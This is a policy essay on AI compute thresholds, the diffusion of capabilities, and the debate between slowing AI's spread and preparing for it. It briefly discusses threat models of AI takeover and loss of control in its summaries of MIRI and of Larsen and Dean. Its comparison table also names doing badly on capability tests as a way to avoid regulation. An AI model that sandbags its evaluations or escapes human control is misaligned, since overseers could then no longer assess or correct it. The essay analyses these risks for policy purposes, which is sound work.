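The 10^26 threshold in the state laws comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about their plans, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. These models are much smaller than chatbots, so the 10^26 threshold would have missed them. The Secretary of Commerce could update both figures without going to Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced its compute thresholds. California kept the 10^26 threshold, as DLA Piper (2025) observes.

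The current federal policy is based on what a model can do. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The definition does not depend on training compute or cost, so a small distilled model could qualify if it performed well enough. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous in biology but harmless in cybersecurity would not qualify. The 2023 order had a separate threshold for biology.

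Developers of qualifying models don't have to do anything. They can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement to get approval before release. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how capable a model must be to qualify.

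The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't overturn a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court to do it. The Justice Department has joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not frontier models or compute (Pillsbury, 2026).

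Congress could override state AI laws directly, and two drafts from 2026 would do so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would set those laws aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

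Neither has become law, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would survive the midterm elections, although a federal standard was possible. For now, SB 53 applies in full, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

### How cheaper inference could still matter

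Cheaper inference can indirectly affect some of these rules, including the revenue test. A developer charging $40 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.2, reaches $500 million in annual revenue by selling 12.5 trillion output tokens. At GPT-5.6 Luna's July price of $1.20, it would need to sell about 417 trillion. Both figures ignore income from input tokens. If prices fall faster than sales grow, a company could serve far more people than today's large developers and still have only the lighter duties. An open-weight developer earns nothing from copies that other people run, however many there are.

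In the EU, low prices could instead bring more models under stricter rules. The number of users is one of the criteria for designating a model below the 10^25 threshold, and a cheap model will tend to attract more users, though the Commission would still have to decide to designate it.

Rules based on capability have a different problem, because the result of a test such as the National Security Agency's may depend on how many tokens the testers let a reasoning model use. If they keep that budget fixed while tokens get cheaper, attackers may soon be able to afford much longer attempts than the government tested. A model that fell short of the definition in the official test could then meet it in ordinary use.

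The EU does count one kind of inference, which is inference a developer uses to generate private training data. Generating a trillion tokens with the 3.8-billion-parameter model takes about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train it. A lower price for those tokens changes the count only if it comes from using less arithmetic per token. Halving that arithmetic would halve the count for the same data.

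## Slow the spread or prepare for it

Governments can learn that a model has a dangerous capability by requiring developers to test and report, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Some researchers want to keep such capabilities from most people for as long as possible, or to stop developers from creating them at all. Others expect the capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and want to use the time before then to build defences.

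Both groups start from much the same account of how AI capabilities spread, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) developed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their account concerns the cost of training a model, not the price of using one.

### From the leader to everyone else

The money a developer spends on training buys a number of operations, which depends on the price of chips. How good a model those operations produce depends on the algorithms. Pilz and colleagues write this as:

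performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. With either improvement, training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, also gets more performance for the same money, which is the performance effect.

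Suppose the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year, which is close to the rate in two older examples in the paper. Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. The company Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

In this example, a leader spends $900 million on its best model each year and a follower spends $100 million. At the start, training a model with a dangerous ability, Capability X, would cost $2.7 billion. The last two columns show what each budget buys, in starting-year prices.

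| Year | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Leader's $900 million buys | Follower's $100 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1 | $900 million | $2.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2 | $300 million | $8.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 3 | $100 million | $24.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

The leader gets Capability X after one year and the follower after three. By the time the follower gets it, the leader can train a model that would have cost $24.3 billion at the start. The leader still gets nine times as much for its money as the follower, and it has probably found other capabilities, some of them also dangerous.

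With constant budgets, the follower's delay is:

lag = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly fall in training cost)

In the example, the follower's lag is ln(9) / ln(3), or two years. An individual with $10,000 would lag the leader by about ten years. If training costs fell 13-fold a year, these lags would shrink to about ten months and about four and a half years, but Epoch AI didn't measure training costs.

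Real leaders also keep raising their budgets. If the leader in this example tripled its spending every year, it would have Capability X after six months instead of twelve, while the follower would still need three years. The gap would grow to two and a half years only because the leader got there sooner, so nobody would have extra time before the follower had the capability too.

The example assumes that both developers have the same algorithms, but frontier companies increasingly keep theirs secret, which slows followers down. Followers catch up more easily when performance nears a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage on that task. The leading developer also does not always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly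 a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A dangerous biological tool could therefore come from a fairly small laboratory.

Publishing a model's weights matters more than any of this, because the follower then doesn't have to train anything. If the leader releases its model in year one, the follower gets Capability X two years early, and an individual who can afford to run the model gets it about ten years early. Thieves who steal the weights also get it early. Selling access spreads the capability too, but the developer keeps control.

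The two effects also apply to users. When the price of a given capability falls, more people can afford it, and people who keep spending the same amount get a better model. Tabarrok's point that the leading models are getting cheaper as well as smarter is about the second group. It gives little reassurance about a fixed dangerous capability, unless some of that group use the better model for defence.

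### The case for preparing

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes what the access effect means in practice. A government can track who is closest to human-level AI by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters, but to stop novices from getting help to hack the power grid, it has to watch more people and more machines every year. Toner writes that a task which once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

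She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, and build the newest models' hacking skills into defensive software before attackers have them. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas as a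 sketch.

Toner also supports some delay. She favors the common practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, because this makes the buffer end later. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer by letting it start earlier. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. That buffer has now lasted more than a year.

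Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, put less faith in controlling models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. An attacker trying to trick a company's employee might ask it to summarise some public profiles and write a persuasive email, but so might a marketing department. They therefore argue that the best defences against phishing are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, and that the best defences against bioweapons are controls on the materials and equipment an attacker has to buy.

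Narayanan and Kapoor call the broader strategy resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning. It includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and AI tools for defenders. It also includes promoting competition through open models, although they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

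They object to nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, partly because of cost. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, a state can easily afford to train one, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also think relying on a few closely guarded models is fragile, because a single leak of weights could undo years of restriction and a flaw in a shared model would affect everyone who builds on it. Their example of a shared flaw is the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

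Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, they argue, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit even paid access. They see no obvious limit to such controls. And if nonproliferation were the main defence, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave little other protection.

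Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the same essay that restricting access might help in the short run, and that governments have done little to build resilience. The executive can restrict a few companies with one decision, but building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the US federal government isn't known for doing well. This is a difficulty for a strategy that depends on using a few months efficiently.

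*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents preparation as a complement to control that becomes more necessary as the number of developers grows. Heim co-wrote that paper, the paper on compute efficiency and the defence of training-compute thresholds, so he evidently sees no contradiction between preparation and control.

### The case for slowing

The buffer helps only if someone can build a defence before it runs out. Pilz and colleagues generally favour defensive preparation, but they doubt that this will always be possible. In their example, a protein model helps someone design a toxic agent. Even a much more capable model might not find a cure, so the defenders' lead would help little. In areas like this, Pilz and colleagues want governments to restrict the capability before many actors have it.

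Early action is even more valuable for open models, because nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that holds a model back for a year and finds it harmless loses a year of sales and useful research, but can still release it. Caution therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks most open models are safe.

In her essay, Toner argues against a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. As Toner describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. These measures would continue indefinitely. For rivalry between major powers, the three instead propose that each state deter the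 others from a dash for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. They mainly fear that people would lose control of such a system, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

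The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new training runs of that size.

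To make secret training difficult, the agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, the rate used in the European Commission's H100 example, they could finish a hidden training run of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about four years.

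Better algorithms would erode these limits. At the threefold yearly improvement in the earlier example, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 after about four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, along with research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions are far more intrusive than counting chips, but without them the cap on training would allow more capable models every year.

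They also argue against waiting, because verification gets harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign the agreement, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and accepting some risk of authoritarian abuse.

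In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more modest plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an outside auditor check the figures, and then move chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, the share used for this research falls from 64% to about 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

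Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. MIRI's agreement is one option they mention.

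The audit is the difficult part. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the hardware and the data, then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. It could publish the totals every two weeks. The longer version of the proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), lists ways to cheat, such as using somebody else's chips or labelling capability research as something else. They say the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%.

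The technology analyst Ben Thompson raises a different complaint about pacing in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), written two months before this proposal. He accepts that Anthropic's call to "pace the frontier" is sincere but argues that slower progress would also solve several business problems for the leading companies. He may well be right. Pacing could still be good policy even if it benefits those companies, but his argument is a reason to insist on outside auditors.

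These plans slow different things. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to limit the access effect, so that dangerous capabilities reach fewer people. Larsen and Dean want to slow the arrival of new capabilities, but their plan would give customers more than twice as many chips, which could easily make existing capabilities cheaper. MIRI's agreement would restrict both access and new capabilities, though it couldn't take back what developers have already published, such as gpt-oss-120B, which fits comfortably on 16 H100s.

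### What a 13-fold fall adds to each case

Toner, the Princeton pair, MIRI and Hendrycks's group all wrote before Epoch AI published its figure in September 2026, so we can only infer how they would react to it. Larsen and Dean wrote afterwards, but about how companies divide up their chips rather than what customers pay.

Toner could fairly say that the figure supports her. If a dangerous task cost $10,000 when it first became possible and followed the steep early decline that Roodman and Bye found, it would cost about $270 after a year. High prices would hold off poorly funded attackers only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably add that costs fall just as much for hospitals and schools.

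But the 13-fold fall in cost doesn't by itself show that control is infeasible, because the developer of a closed model can still turn customers away, however low the price. The claim that surveillance of data centres becomes impractical depends on the cost of training, which the 13-fold figure doesn't measure.

People who want to restrict open weights can also point out that a model someone has already downloaded gets cheaper to run only through better chips and better software. Over three years, better chips alone would cut that cost about 3.3-fold, while the price of a fixed level of performance would fall about 2,200-fold. To get most of the difference, the person would need a newer, more efficient model or would have to distil the old one into a smaller one. Withholding the next open model would therefore keep them from much of the saving, even though nobody can withdraw the models already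 published.

Cheaper inference complicates Larsen and Dean's proposal. Their 15% cap includes the inference that a company's own AI agents run for capability research, measured in chip-hours. If better algorithms get more work out of each chip-hour, a company could stay within the cap and still speed up its research. The cap would have to tighten over time to have the same effect.

### How each side answers the other

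People who favour slowing the spread ask what happens when defences aren't ready. Toner grants that unready defences could lead to disaster, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years. She still thinks using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to block access permanently.

Over a year or two, slowing the spread and preparing for it complement each other. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their networks and attackers will have a new hacking capability in nine. A nine-month delay would give the hospitals enough time, and so would a forecast that got them started nine months sooner. If the hospitals do nothing, though, the delay only postpones the attacks. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two, which she supports. The serious disagreement is with those who want to hold a capability back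 indefinitely.

The main objection from those who favor preparing is that lasting control requires ever harsher measures. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of control to say where they would stop. MIRI gives specific limits, including the number of chips a person may own, although it would let the coalition change the training thresholds later. To address the worry about a sudden breakthrough in cheap training, MIRI would also restrict the research that might produce one. That answer is consistent, but it gives governments control over what researchers may study, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan warned about.

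MIRI would reply that advocates of adaptation are weighing the wrong danger. Email filters and DNA screening might limit what a criminal can do with AI, but MIRI doesn't expect people to recover from losing control of a superintelligent system. Toner explicitly leaves that risk out of her argument and is much less confident that adaptation would work against it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same defences to help against catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend, though they call that risk speculative. Someone who agrees with MIRI about loss of control could accept everything Toner says about terrorists and still want the treaty.

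### The facts in dispute

Long, dangerous tasks such as breaking into a network may get cheaper much more slowly than answering the exam questions used in benchmarks. If so, cost alone will keep small groups from carrying them out for years, and the case for urgent restrictions on access weakens. If the cost of these tasks falls as fast as it does on the benchmarks, high prices will give defenders far less time to prepare.

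The sides also disagree about how long a capability stays under its developer's control. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months, which would barely cover a round of software updates. Toner allows for years in some cases, which might be long enough to build a vaccine factory. Measurements of how long open-weight models take to catch up can narrow this range.

Delay helps only if defenders can use the time, and whether they can probably varies by field. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines. Biology has no equivalent, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Someone could reasonably favour preparing for AI-assisted hacking but restricting AI capabilities that could help people make pathogens.

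How long controls on chips and training runs remain effective depends on how fast the compute needed to train a given capability falls. Suppose a government limits training runs to a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If that requirement falls threefold a year, developers could train such a model within the limit after a little over four years. If it falls 13-fold a year, they could do so in less than two.

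## Keep compute thresholds or replace them

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a law that covers only models trained with at least 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will miss more and more of the models that have that capability. Critics conclude that governments should use a different criterion to decide which models to regulate. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept the premise, but they never expected a threshold to cover every dangerous model.

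### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this view, in which compute is used only to pick out models for a closer look. They argue that crossing a threshold should trigger light duties that a developer can later drop, while burdensome and lasting duties should depend on test results. They point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration and investigates thoroughly only if they do.

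Under this arrangement, if the threshold catches a harmless model by mistake, the developer pays only for some paperwork and a round of testing, which is little next to the tens of millions of dollars spent on training. Heim and Koessler also want developers to be able to relax their precautions if a model turns out to be safe. EU law roughly allows this, but California law doesn't.

Heim and Koessler care most about the frontier, which in mid-2024 meant training runs of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. New dangers should appear there first, because nobody has seen what models larger than any before can do. Once a regulator learns that models of a certain strength can help design a pathogen, for example, it can warn other governments and start on defences. That knowledge stays useful when cheaper models catch up, so the threshold doesn't have to cover those models for this purpose. Heim and Koessler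 leave them partly to other rules, and think most requirements in AI law shouldn't depend on compute at all.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise argues that thresholds for compute, capabilities and estimated risk have different functions, so none can replace the others.

Later defences are more guarded. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the thresholds as simple and clean but imprecise. At the time, no known model had crossed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, mostly lists ways the count goes wrong. Its writers still see a use for compute, partly because regulators can compare it across companies. They also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend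 the most on compute.

### Two complaints that need opposite remedies

One complaint about compute thresholds is that dangerous models fall below them, because better algorithms, distillation or long reasoning make a model more capable for the same training compute. Another is that harmless models rise above them, because developers spend more and chips get cheaper. People often conflate these complaints. Both can be true at once, but moving the threshold to fix one problem makes the other worse.

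Critics of compute thresholds complain that they cover harmless models, and the number of models covered is forecast to rise sharply. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, and of a handful of others that probably had. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Most of those will presumably be ordinary commercial models that stronger ones have long since overtaken. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the most common criticism of the threshold in California's SB 1047 was also that it would cover harmless models. The bill's sponsors added the $100 million cost test in response.

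Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP. The compute of frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, as in the earlier example of a leader and a follower. This is how the threshold would have to move to solve each problem:

| Year | To keep pace with frontier training runs | To keep covering the same capability |
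| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two figures are more than 3,000 times apart. A threshold at the higher figure would exempt smaller developers, but also almost every model behind the frontier. The lower one would cover training runs that cost about $260,000 at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so the regulator would also have to supervise universities and small startups.

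Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma. They treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability. If hospitals have secured their networks, a model that could have broken into them two years ago is less of a threat, and the threshold can stay where it is or even rise. Toner's adaptation buffer would therefore help regulators as well as defenders.

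The table leaves out the price of inference. That price matters mainly to the complaint that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, because cheaper inference makes longer reasoning affordable.

### What the count leaves out

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) made the best-known early case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to track. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion.

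These comparisons count parameters, which can be a misleading guide to training compute. A small model trained on far more text, like the Commission's 600-million-parameter example, can use as much compute as a large one. Hooker's figures show that small models have become much better, but they probably understate the training compute that took.

Her argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but regulators want to know when it will be able to do something dangerous. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. They have found that the ability to write code improves fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improve erratically. So regulators had no good way to infer from the evidence that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker found no government that had justified its choice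 of threshold.

The separate biology threshold in Biden's 2023 order shows how this can go wrong. One protein model exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker judged that the model did not pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the biology threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, so that only the much higher general threshold applied.

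Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. This fairly answers her complaint that FLOP doesn't measure risk, since a filter needs only a rough connection to risk. But it doesn't help with deciding where to set the threshold, which Heim and Koessler concede involves a lot of uncertainty.

Dean Ball, who later wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives large developers a reason to use less compute. Startups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls already have other reasons to do so. A threshold does add an incentive, but compute is so expensive that large developers would economise without any law. The legal analysis *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on FLOP may not last if new model designs keep making training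 more efficient, even if nobody is trying to avoid the rules.

#### Uncounted and undercounted training

Some training compute adds far more capability than the rest, but a simple total counts it all equally. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though o1's extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's original training. Spending that extra compute on more of the original training would have barely changed the score. Part of o1's gain, however, came from letting it reason for longer when answering.

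Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the main training run, partly because later stages used so little compute. That advice looks much weaker now, because Epoch AI reported a year later that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Heim and Koessler did suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for better methods after the main run, which would have offset some of the uncounted compute.

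Distillation can produce a capable model whose training compute falls below the threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. That ratio may not hold for today's much larger models. If it did, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into one trained with 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

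Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, and most rules don't mention the compute these take. Counting every such item would make the total more complete but harder to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what a developer should do about training runs that crash and restart, or about a model that keeps learning after release. They also ask whether a small model inherits a large model's status if it is trained with a better method that the large model discovered. The European Commission has settled a few of these questions, for instance by excluding failed experiments, but American states could each settle them differently.

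#### Longer reasoning

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how a model could gain capability after its training compute is fixed. He offers a rule of thumb, in powers of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × increase in inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, which is well above California's threshold, even though its own training compute is well below the EU's.

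Ruiloba Portilla tested this concern on later data and concluded that thresholds remain useful. He estimates that about 25 times as much inference can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, which is almost exactly Ord's figure. They differ on how far a developer can take this trade before scores level off. Ord had also noted these plateaus, but he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference probably can't make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. A gain equivalent to ten times the training compute looks realistic, and that is enough to make a model just under a threshold perform like one well over it.

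Cheaper inference makes such jumps affordable. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an answer of that quality would cost one cent after about 3.6 years. Most of the fall would come from newer models rather than from the old one becoming cheaper to run, and some of those newer models could also be below the threshold.

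Ord considers counting inference compute toward the threshold but sees a serious problem: compute thresholds regulate dangerous models themselves, while a combined count would regulate how people use them. A downloaded model that was exempt would become covered if its owner let it reason for longer. He suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding one of perhaps 10^24 for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, which would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. But reasoning is now so common that the lower threshold would soon apply to most serious models, renewing the complaint that thresholds cover harmless ones.

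He also worries that developers will use long reasoning during training. A model reasons at length to produce good answers, the developer trains a new model to give those answers quickly, and the cycle repeats. Cheap inference would lower the cost of each cycle. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in much this way. After 40 days, the program played at roughly the level of a human professional even without searching through possible moves. It isn't clear that language models can improve as much, and Ruiloba Portilla found conditions suitable for such a loop but no direct evidence that developers run one.

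These changes make frontier AI development harder to monitor. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could once track chips and energy to see who was building larger models, and could roughly predict what those models could do. Inference can run in many smaller data centres, so a regulator monitoring the largest sites would see less of it.

### Comparing the replacements

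The proposed replacements differ in whether developers know in advance that a rule will apply to them and in how easily they can avoid it. In the last column of this table, a "cheap copy" is a later model from another developer with the same dangerous capability at a much lower cost.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Easiest way around it | Covers a cheap copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, fixed | Yes | Distil a stronger model or reason for longer | Rarely |
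| Training compute, tied to the largest model | Roughly | Same | Almost never |
| Training compute, lowered every year | Yes | Same | Sometimes, along with many harmless models |
| Company's research spending | Yes | Split the spending between companies | Only if the copier also spends heavily |
| Company's revenue | Mostly | Give the model away or delay sales | Only if the copier also sells a lot |
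| Users or volume of inference | No | Publish the weights and let others run them | Only if it becomes popular |
| Tested capabilities | No | Do badly on the test or avoid it | Yes, if somebody tests it |

### A threshold that moves

Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that follows the largest training run automatically, perhaps at a tenth of its compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a company could lose its duties because a rival trained a model with more than ten times as much compute, even though the company's own model was no less dangerous. Regulators would also need to know the compute of the largest run, which companies don't always publish.

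Hooker prefers a percentile threshold. Governments would rank each year's models on an index that includes compute, general performance and tests for specific dangers, then examine the top 5% to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises with wages. Examining a predictable number of models each year would help new government institutes build expertise, and the rule would apply to models people already use rather than only to larger ones released later.

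A percentile threshold doesn't measure how many models can help with an attack, just as a relative poverty line doesn't measure how many people can't afford food. If developers release 1,000 models in a year and 200 of them have a dangerous capability, the top 5% includes at most 50 of the 200. Developers also wouldn't know whether their models were in the top 5% until the ranking came out.

Lowering the threshold on a published schedule gives developers more certainty, but legislators would have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress years ahead. If they lower it threefold a year and the true rate is fivefold, the threshold will be almost eight times too high after four years. They could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts each model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would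 count as 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by today's standards.

Effective compute would solve much of the problem if anyone could measure it reliably. Researchers would first have to agree on which performance test to use, and a developer that reported its effective compute might reveal how good its secret methods are. Heim and Koessler think companies can use the measure internally but advise regulators not to use it yet.

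### Company spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the amount is only an illustration. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers and expect this group to change more slowly than the technology.

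A spending rule works well for cheap models from large companies. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1 in 2024, and it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Their rule would make OpenAI responsible for o1-mini because of the company's research spending, however little compute the model took. The same would apply to a system of dozens of small models working together.

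The rule can also cover more than models. If a thief steals a secret method that makes training ten times cheaper, other developers may obtain dangerous capabilities much sooner. A law about models might not require anyone to guard the method, but a law about companies could. A law about companies could also require developers to report new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

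Companies might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that this would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. They are probably right about the largest firms. Deciding which of a company's projects count as advanced AI research would be harder.

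A fixed dollar threshold still goes out of date. Anthropic alone spends about $10 billion a quarter on computing, so $1 billion a year is no longer a high threshold for a frontier company. As spending grows across the industry, the rule will cover more developers some way behind the frontier, which brings back the complaint that thresholds capture harmless models.

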